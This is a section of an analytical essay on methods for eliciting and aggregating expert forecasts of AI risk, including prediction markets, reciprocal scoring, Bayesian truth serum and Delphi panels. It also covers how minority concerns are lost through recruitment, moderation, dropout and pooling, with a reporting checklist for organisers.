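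Contracts on disasters that leave survivors can pay out, but long ones tie up money. Suppose a five-year contract that pays $1 if a disaster happens costs 3 cents, and a trader knows that the true probability is 1%. The trader can buy the opposite contract for 97 cents. It is worth 99 cents on average, a gain of about 2% over five years, while a savings account paying 4% a year would earn about 22%. Betting against the disaster beats saving only if the original contract's price is above about 19 cents, and betting on it beats saving only if the price is below about 0.8 cents. Any price in between could persist, so the market could rank two risks in that range in the wrong order for years. On a one-month contract, the same 2% gain would easily beat the interest. Some exchanges now pay interest on money in open positions, which removes most of this problem before fees.

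A contract also needs an outcome that someone can check. Deaths from a cyberattack are countable, at least roughly. The centralisation of power was near the top on every measure in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, but people could argue for decades about whether it had happened, as they could about the loss of consensus reality. An exchange could offer a narrower contract, such as one on how many AI developers control most of the world's computing power in 2030, but this would cover only part of what worried the panel.

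Prediction market prices exist mainly for risks that are near-term, countable and dramatic enough to attract traders. A group that ranks risks by these prices is limited to the risks that traders and exchanges chose for their own purposes. It should treat the lack of a price as a lack of information, since a diffuse harm with no contract may be worse than any harm that has one.

Tournaments can cover more distant events than markets can because participants don't have to put up money. Metaculus, a site where forecasters compete mainly for reputation, has long hosted questions on whether a catastrophe will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and, if so, whether AI will be the cause. But users can't learn their scores on these questions for decades, so they have little reason to spend a week on their answers.

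### Rewarding forecasts of other people's answers

Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against other forecasters' answers instead of the unknown outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing people with strong forecasting records into two groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a version of this method.

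Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the method using the idea of a Schelling point, an answer that people choose when they have to match each other without communicating. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, each person does best by aiming for accuracy too. But other answers can also be Schelling points. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all do serious research and answer 500 million, or all do a quick web search and answer 100 million, and in either case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that one person known to work hard can rule out the lazy solutions, provided that everyone who does the research reaches the same answer. That condition is hard to meet for AI risk, and a well-known survey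 figure, such as AI researchers' median of 5% for extinction, gives forecasters an easy number to agree on.

To test the method, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, including oil prices and COVID-19 cases, about four weeks ahead. They randomly assigned each person a rule for winning one of five $100 prizes.

| Who won the prizes | People | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| People closest to the real outcome | 423 | −0.53 |
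| People closest to a panel of superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| People drawn at random | 433 | −0.34 |

The scale shows error relative to the average of the group with random prizes, and lower numbers mean better forecasts. Predicting the superforecasters' answers worked about as well as predicting the outcome. On a second measure, which also covered the ranges people gave, it worked slightly less well (−0.51, against −0.61 for predicting the outcome).

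This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder, but the 17 superforecasters in the test were competing to be closest to the real outcome. That gave them a reason to be accurate, and everyone else was trying to match their answers. A question about 2100 lacks this advantage. When two groups forecast extinction and are rewarded only for predicting each other, nothing corrects a mistake they share.

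Reciprocal scoring can also reward people for hiding what they believe. Someone who puts the risk from misaligned AI at 20% but expects the other group's median to be 2% does best by answering 2%. The organisers then see agreement and don't learn that this person disagrees. This differs from herding because the forecaster need not have seen anyone else's answer or changed their mind. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters have no reason to expect bias from a group with a strong record. But a group that has forecast other events well may not forecast AI catastrophes well.

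Private information creates a similar problem. Forecasters who know something the other group doesn't have reason to leave it out of their answers. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But if the fact comes from confidential tests at an AI company and each outsider has a 0.1% chance of finding it, the chance that all 50 miss it is about 95%. Even if one person finds it, the team's median moves only if that person persuades many of the others.

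Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a more modest use, identifying good forecasters. Scoring people on how well they predict the crowd measures skill almost as well as scoring them on outcomes, and the results are available immediately. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want to apply such scores to long-range scenarios, explanations and proposed safeguards as well. They argue this would be worthwhile even if it improved planning only one to five years ahead.

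Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, gives people with minority views more reason to be honest. Each member gives their own answer and also predicts what share of the panel will give each answer. The reward for their own answer is

log (actual share giving that answer / predicted share)

where the predicted share is a kind of average of everyone's predictions. A separate reward goes to people who predict the shares well. Suppose 30% of a panel say that AI is likelier than nuclear war to cause a catastrophe, but members had predicted that only 20% would. That answer earns log (30 / 20), or 0.41 with natural logarithms. The opposite answer earns log (70 / 80), or −0.13, even though most of the panel gave it.

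The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. It relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Members who worry about AI will then expect their view to be more common than the rest of the panel predicts, so they expect an honest answer to earn the largest reward. Karger and colleagues cite research in which the method made people more honest in online surveys, though honest answers can still be wrong. The proof assumes a large panel whose members start from the same assumptions, which two camps with different views of how the world changes probably don't. A group of friends could also agree in advance to give an unusual answer and share the reward.

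### Early signs and conditional questions

Organisers can instead ask about near-term events connected to the distant risk. This rewards forecasters for predicting those events accurately, but not for judging correctly how strongly the events bear on the catastrophe.

LEAP includes many questions of this kind. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. By 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was close to the median forecast with more than seven months left in the year, which gives some reason to trust the members who expected faster progress.

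It is much harder to use such questions to tell whose estimate of catastrophe is right. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration would have raised their risk estimate from 0.1% to about 1% if testers found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But they gave such a finding by 2030 only about a 1% chance. To be consistent, they should lower their estimate only to about 0.09% if testers found no such thing by then. They therefore expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

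Conditional questions ask how likely a catastrophe is if something else happens first, such as a new law. In a conditional market, the exchange refunds all trades if the condition isn't met, so traders have an incentive to predict what will happen in worlds where the law passes. This can differ from what the law causes. In this invented example, a licensing law halves the risk whether or not a serious AI incident occurs first.

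| | Chance of this situation | Chance the law passes | Catastrophe with the law | Catastrophe without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | 20% | 80% | 5% | 10% |
| No incident | 80% | 10% | 0.5% | 1% |

In this example, governments mostly pass the law after a serious incident, when the danger is already high. Accurate conditional prices would be 3.5% with the law and 1.5% without it, so a reader could conclude that the law more than doubles the risk.

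Karger and colleagues make the same point about mask mandates, which governments are more likely to introduce when many people are dying. They suggest asking forecasters to assume that the policy starts immediately and everything else stays the same. This separates the policy's effect from the conditions that prompted it, but nobody can observe what happens both with and without the policy, so they combine the question with reciprocal scoring. Two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of US COVID-19 deaths under 11 single policies and two combinations, which produced a ranking of the policies. An AI panel could rank safeguards in the same way. Its ranking would take into account how much good extra effort would do, which rankings of danger leave out, but panelists would still have an incentive to predict the majority view.

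### The share that became a probability

LEAP also asked its members to predict each other's judgments, and its organisers misreported the result. In the first survey, in summer 2025, members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by the end of 2030. Members then forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

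On average, the experts forecast that 23% of people would choose the rapid-progress scenario. In November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario. But a forecast of how many people will choose an answer is different from the probability that the answer is right, so two members with very different beliefs about the scenario can both answer 23%.

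| | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 10% | 95% | 15% | 23% |
| Member 2 | 25% | 80% | 4% | 23% |

The best answer also depends on how the organisers score it. Member 1 should answer 23% if the penalty is the squared error, but 15% if it is the absolute distance from the result, because 15% is the more likely outcome. Some members probably never did such a calculation and gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, and nobody can now tell which members did this.

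Readers pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected the report and its announcement. *Introducing LEAP* now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario, and 28% to choose the slow one. The correction also puts the order of the two scenarios in doubt. Slow progress still has the higher number, but members could have thought rapid progress more likely if they expected their colleagues to be reluctant to call any progress "rapid".

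Researchers at the institute defended the question itself. They said people might still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but a panel vote would give a definite result that the organisers could use to reward accuracy. They also trusted the panel's collective judgement more than any one member's, and thought asking about the group would separate its judgement from the views of a stubborn individual. The report had 18 questions, and they said its main findings didn't depend on this one. Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the report, added that other questions covered the full range of possible progress better.

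These are reasonable arguments for including the question, but not for reading the answers as probabilities. The organisers could also have asked members for their own probability, which would have added one line to the form. They could have scored the forecast of the vote and published both numbers, so readers could see when members expected the panel to disagree with them.

One question in the 2026 survey avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert answered 80%. This is the probability of a definite event, but the event is a vote, so a member who expects the panel to be slow to recognise such a system should give a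 lower number than their own probability that it will exist.

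## How minority concerns are lost and how to keep them

Paying forecasters to predict the majority's answer gives anyone with an unusual view a reason to hide it. Minority views can also disappear at most other steps of an exercise, and the published ranking may look the same whether the panel agreed or lost its dissenters. The best evidence is from group discussions, where members tend to repeat what everyone knows and overlook what only one of them knows. It is much less clear whether dissenters are especially likely to leave Delphi studies.

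### Eight ways to lose one warning

Suppose a nurse has seen an AI symptom checker give dangerous advice in a local language its developers never tested. The table shows what happens to the nurse's warning during a panel exercise.

| Step | How the warning can disappear |
|---|---|
| Invitations | The organisers recruit from universities and AI companies and never contact the nurse. |
| Moderation | A moderator deletes the warning as off-topic or merges it into "inaccurate answers". |
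| Discussion | Members talk about risks they have all read about, and the nurse keeps quiet. |
| Revision | The nurse sees that most members rated the risk as minor and lowers the rating. |
| Dropout | The nurse has no time for the third round. |
| Trimming | An analyst removes the highest and lowest answers. |
| Pooling | The organisers publish a median, which can stay the same even if 49 of 100 members share the nurse's view. |
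| Write-up | The summary covers only the top five risks. |

Later steps can't recover concerns that were left out when participants were invited. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI. Only six had an author from the Global South, and 38 lacked participant feedback during survey design. Fourteen claimed to have representative samples, but even a representative sample can miss a small group. If a harm falls on 1% of the population, a random panel of 100 people has a 37% chance of including nobody affected.

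Surveys can also be accurate about most people but unreliable about a minority. Tahaei and colleagues cite two sets of British results that put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% and 6%. There was no such discrepancy for the European majority.

### What moderators removed in 2023

The Collective Intelligence Project set its moderation rules before the public exercise with OpenAI began. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive or irrelevant statements, and statements the organisers "could not action on". Their example of the last kind was "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL."

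Setting the rules in advance was good practice, because it stopped the organisers from inventing a rule to remove an unwelcome result. But they seem to have applied this one unevenly. They kept a call for sufficient regulation and a call to get rid of regulations in the pool, although OpenAI cannot pass or repeal laws. They also addressed some of their recommendations to governments, which could act on a demand to stop developing AI.

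The removal matters because the organisers concluded that people want regulation. If the statement had stayed in the pool, participants could have shown whether some of them wanted something stricter. It might have lost most of its contests, as the call to let AI run wild did, and readers would then know it was unpopular.

Recruitment may also have reduced the number of participants who thought nobody should build AI. The organisers told prospective participants that the researchers wanted to build AI in line with the public's values, which gave people with that view less reason to join. The methodology section also doesn't give the number of participants' statements that moderators removed. Future organisers could publish the number removed for each reason, along with the text of all removed statements except abusive ones. They could also keep statements that nobody should build AI in the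 vote and label them as outside the company's power.

### Hidden profiles

Even when moderators let a warning through, someone in the group still has to mention it. In a hidden profile, group members can identify the best option only by combining facts that they hold separately. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested whether groups do this. Students met in groups of four to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had the most good points, but in some groups the researchers divided the facts so that A looked bad to each member. The table shows one such division.

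| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 8 positive, 4 negative | 4 positive, 4 negative |
| What each member read | 2 positive, 4 negative | 4 positive, 1 negative |

Each member had two different good points about A, so together the group had all eight. The researchers also warned members that others might know things they didn't. When all members read all the facts, 83% of 18 groups chose A, compared with only 18% of 38 groups when the facts were divided among members. In the version shown, discussion made things worse, raising support for B from 61% of members to 75%.

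Across the experiment, 25 groups started with three members favouring one candidate and one favouring another, and the lone member's candidate never won. Some of those lone members were probably mistaken, since the count includes groups whose members had all read all the facts. But all seven groups that chose A even though the facts were divided among their members had started with at least two members who favoured A. This suggests that the nurse would have a better chance with an ally on the panel.

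A fact that only one member knows is less likely to come up, partly because only one person can mention it. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. In a group of four, a fact that everyone knows has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of coming up, while a fact that one member knows has a 30% chance. On a panel of 12, the chances are 99% and 30%. Stasser and Titus add that people tend to recall and mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

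Later research supports the original finding. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies in which groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the same information. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the same meta-analysis, groups that pooled more of their separate facts made better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups with financial incentives still chose the inferior option most of the time.

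Sharing every fact may not be enough, because people also discount facts that weigh against their first choice. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason even if their members shared every fact.

The researchers designed these experiments so that one member's knowledge pointed to the right answer. The results show what happens in that situation, but not how often it occurs on real panels. It seems most likely on AI panels that mix professions or include people who have seen confidential tests.

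### Revision and dropout

Written rounds avoid some problems of live discussion, but members can still give up a view when they see how few people share it. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) describes an experiment in which members were more likely to move towards the group if the feedback showed more than 75% agreement. A lone dissenter is therefore under the most pressure, though a large majority can be good evidence that the dissenter is wrong.

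When Delphi panel members revise their answers, many of the changes are away from the consensus. *Nature and Predictors of Response Changes in Modified-Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov and Chen) found that members changed 47% of 1,846 answers, moving 28% towards the consensus and 19% away from it. Fish (2020) found in three Delphi surveys that more items reached consensus after members revised their scores. Important reasons for the changes included having time to reflect and trying to see an item from someone else's perspective. Some dissent is therefore lost because members learn, as the rounds are meant to help them do.

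Losing minority views through dropout is harder to defend. *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* warns that panelists with minority opinions may be more likely to leave, which would make the remaining panel look more united than the original one. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* repeats the warning and adds that researchers seldom report such changes openly. Neither warning is a measured result, and Schifano and Niederberger, who reviewed 287 Delphi studies, consider the reasons for dropout unclear and under-researched.

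For *Core outcomes in neonatology*, Webbe, Duffy and colleagues (2019) ran a three-round Delphi study to decide which outcomes every trial on newborns in hospital should report.

| Group | Started | Finished | Share finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents and former patients | 244 | 53 | 22% |
| Nurses and therapists | 53 | 33 | 62% |
| Doctors | 83 | 59 | 71% |
| Researchers | 34 | 28 | 82% |

Parents and former patients fell from 59% of the panel to 31%, and their views were distinctive. In the first round, their average scores had a correlation of only 0.51 with the doctors' scores, compared with 0.96 between the doctors and researchers. People who left after the first round had scored 19 outcomes differently from those who stayed to the end, and for two outcomes the difference could have affected whether they made the final list. Webbe and colleagues suggest that parents may have left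 because they were busy caring for children. Dropout can therefore remove a minority view even if nobody leaves because they disagree.

For example, suppose 80% of parents and former patients and 40% of researchers call an outcome critical. In the two groups combined, that is 75% of everyone who started but only 66% of those who finished. A 70% threshold would keep the outcome if everyone who started is counted and drop it if only those who finished are, even though nobody changed their mind. Webbe and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring more than 70% agreement in each group separately.

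About half the panel in *Defining Quality Standards for Intensive Home Based Treatment Programs for Youth* left between rounds, but the study found no significant difference in first-round ratings between those who left and those who stayed. With only 74 people and a strict statistical test, it could have missed a small or moderate difference.

Organisers can reduce the loss of minority concerns by letting people return after missing a round. In *Two different invitation approaches for consecutive rounds of a Delphi survey*, Boel, Navarro-Compán and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 376 people into two groups. They invited everyone in the first group to every round, but invited members of the second only if they had answered the previous round. The overall response rate was 61% in the first group and 46% in the second, and the two groups' final lists were nearly the same. Inviting everyone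 again takes little effort, so organisers should do it even though it may not change the ranking.

In the Delphi study of 24 AI risks by Saeri and colleagues, 58 of the 272 members left before the end. If their estimates of catastrophe had been ten points higher than everyone else's, leaving them out would have lowered the average by 2.1 points, enough to change the order of some risks. An analyst could check for such a gap by comparing the first-round answers of those who left and those who stayed. *STrengthening the Reporting Of Pharmacogenetic Studies* describes a simple way to do this, which is to plot each member's average first-round score, grouped by whether they returned.

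### Disclaimers that don't locate the disagreement

A view can last through every round and still be missing from the write-up. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its content as a "broad consensus" and says that no member is expected to endorse every point. This is more candid than claiming unanimity, but the disclaimer applies equally to every sentence, so readers can't tell whether one member objected to a footnote or a third of the panel rejected a main finding.

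The advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report (2026) gave only technical feedback. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member, and the independent experts who contributed to the report collectively had full discretion over its content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). A name on the panel is therefore not a sign that the person agrees with a particular finding, and the list of names doesn't show whose feedback the writers rejected.

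A more useful disclaimer would give the number of members who disagreed with each main finding. For example, it could state that 31 of 40 members agreed with a finding on loss of control, six thought the finding overstated the risk, and three thought it understated the risk.

### Two reasons to keep a minority view

A minority view can deserve attention because it may be right or because the people who hold it may be the ones who will bear the harm. Both reasons apply to the nurse's warning, since the nurse has evidence that the others lack and speaks for patients who could get hurt. For many views, only one reason applies. An engineer who has found a flaw in a safeguard may never suffer from it, while people who fear losing their jobs may have no special knowledge of how soon that will happen.

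A panel that considers a minority view because it may be right should examine the evidence, and can reject the view if the evidence doesn't support it. But if the people who hold the view will bear the harm, they have a claim to be heard on how bad the harm is and who should bear it, even if their forecasts are poor. Parents in the neonatal study, for example, didn't need medical expertise to say that a baby's pain mattered.

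Averages can hide severe harm to a minority even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose one AI risk would cost every person $100 and another would cost 1% of people $8,000 each. The average losses are $100 and $80, so a panel that ranks by the average puts the first risk higher. But each victim of the second risk loses 80 times as much, and a panel could reasonably decide that the second risk matters more for that reason.

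### Cranks, lobbies and vetoes

Some people worry that protecting every minority view would let cranks and lobbies block any conclusion. That worry is justified if protection means a veto. Under a unanimity rule, a lobby would need only one member on the panel to block a conclusion. Even without a lobby, if each of 272 members independently had a 1% chance of rejecting a sound conclusion for bad reasons, the rule would block that conclusion 93% of the time.

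Requiring every group to agree can also hurt the minority it is meant to protect, because a veto does little for a minority that wants something added to a list. In the neonatal study, doctors or researchers could keep an outcome off the provisional list however strongly parents wanted it. At the final meeting, an outcome needed votes from 70% of the 16 people present, so any five could block it. The final list contained nine of the doctors' ten highest-scoring outcomes and nine of the researchers', but only six of the ten that parents and former patients scored highest. The missing four were pain, suffering, parents' bonding with the baby and parental involvement.

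Recording a view is much safer than giving it a veto. In the 2023 exercise, the call to let AI run wild ranked last of 136 entries and did no visible damage. Records still take time to read, and a lobby can try to fill them with its own views. Tobacco companies funded research for decades to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking, and AI companies have similar reasons to encourage doubts about regulation. Organisers can set a word limit, ask dissenters to give their evidence and disclose their financial interests, and count independent sources instead of signatures.

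### What helps, and how well it works

Some of the best evidence supports letting members share facts before they reveal their preferences. Nicholson and colleagues describe experiments on hidden profiles in which 61% of people found the best option if they didn't know what the others preferred, compared with 28% if they did. Of the face-to-face groups that exchanged facts first, 40% solved the problem, compared with 7% of those that began with preferences. A Delphi panel could do the same by sending out members' written reasons before the histogram of ratings. But the experiments tested small groups on problems with a known best answer, so the benefit for AI panels may be smaller.

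Nicholson and colleagues report that groups also did better when members knew who had expertise in what, or when they had to rank all the options instead of just choosing one. In their own experiments, asking groups to imagine that their decision had gone badly wrong and explain why improved both information sharing and decisions in a hiring task.

The evidence for dissent is more mixed. Studies reviewed by Nicholson and colleagues found that genuine minority dissent improved decisions. When researchers instead assigned each member a candidate to defend, members mentioned more of the facts that only they knew, but the decisions got no better. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, appointing a devil's advocate to criticise the favoured option improved decisions but also caused more personal conflict. A devil's advocate also can't raise a concern they have never heard of, and no appointed critic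 would have known about the nurse's language.

Genuine disagreement isn't enough to bring out a missing view either. Stasser and Titus divided the facts in some groups so that members split between candidates B and C. They expected the conflict to reveal the case for A, but it didn't. Organisers should therefore look for people who hold the missing view and, if they can, invite more than one.

The "surprisingly popular" method, which Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published in 2017, tries to detect an informed minority from members' responses alone. Like Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, it collects members' own answers and their predictions of everyone else's, but it uses them to choose the group's answer, which is the one that is more common than members predicted. Suppose 100 members say whether a safeguard will stop a chatbot from helping someone make a bioweapon, and 35 of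 them have seen unpublished tests in which the safeguard failed.

| Answer | Members | Share they expect to say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, it will | 65 | 90% |
| No, it won't | 35 | 75% |

On average, people predict that about 85% (0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 75%) will say yes and 15% will say no. The actual shares are 65% and 35%. "No" is more popular than predicted, so the method chooses it over the majority's answer. The method works here because the people who have seen the tests know that most others haven't, while the majority doesn't expect so much disagreement.

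In the inventors' tests on questions with known answers, such as whether a city is a state capital, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. But if the 35 members had believed a false rumour that they knew most people rejected, the figures could have been the same, and the method would have chosen the rumour. It also can't pick out a very small minority's answer when the panel overestimates how many people hold it. If one member in 100 says no and the panel expects two, "no" is less popular than expected, so the method rejects it. Nor can it settle questions of value. An AI panel should therefore treat a surprisingly popular answer as a reason to ask the members who gave it what they know.

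Publishing results by subgroup and showing the full distribution of answers both take little work, but a subgroup's results don't mean much if it has too few members. Schifano and Niederberger cite advice to analyse subgroups separately if they have 15 to 20 members. The AI Delphi panel had only nine members from frontier companies and 12 from government, and publishing figures for such small groups could also reveal individual answers. Organisers who care about a group's view should recruit enough of its members from the start.

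A minority report is dissenters' short explanation of why they reject a finding. Unlike a histogram, it can preserve the nurse's evidence. Courts have long published dissenting opinions, and later courts have agreed with some of them. In 1896, Justice John Marshall Harlan was the only member of the US Supreme Court to oppose its ruling allowing racial segregation on trains. In 1954, the court ruled unanimously against segregation in public schools. Such examples show little about how often dissenters are right, because people remember the ones who were. A good minority report on AI risk would also state what evidence would change the dissenters' minds, and the majority should reply to the report.

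A record may not lead to any action, so a funder could also reserve a fixed share of money or staff time for minority concerns. Suppose it sets aside $1 million of a $10 million budget. Spending on a concern with a 5% chance of being right is worthwhile if, when the concern is right, the money does more than 20 times as much good as it would on the majority's priorities. If a lobby captured the reserve, it would waste 10% of the budget, but a veto would let it block the entire budget. For people who would bear a harm, fairness justifies the reserve whether or not their forecast is right. The funder should decide beforehand which concerns qualify, such as any that 10% of the panel or half of an affected subgroup ranks first.

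### A reporting checklist

The published record should let readers see where each view went.

| What to publish | What readers can check |
|---|---|
| Who was invited and who took part, by group | whether anyone was there to raise the concern |
| Removed and merged items, with reasons | whether moderators removed a view or only duplicates |
| First-round answers, given before any feedback | how much agreement existed at the start |
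| Changes between rounds, with members' reasons | whether members found new evidence or followed the majority |
| Number finishing in each group, and the first-round answers of those who left | whether agreement grew because dissenters left |
| Full distribution for each risk, including trimmed answers | whether a small cluster of members is far from the rest |
| Results and numbers for each large enough subgroup | whether the people who would bear the harm disagree |
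| Number of members who accept each main finding | where the disagreement is |
| Minority reports, with evidence, interests and a reply | whether the majority dealt with the objection |

A narrow spread in the first-round answers is good evidence that the panel already agreed. If the spread narrows only in later rounds, dissenters may have changed their minds, given in or stopped replying. To judge which, readers need the reasons for the changes and the answers of those who dropped out.
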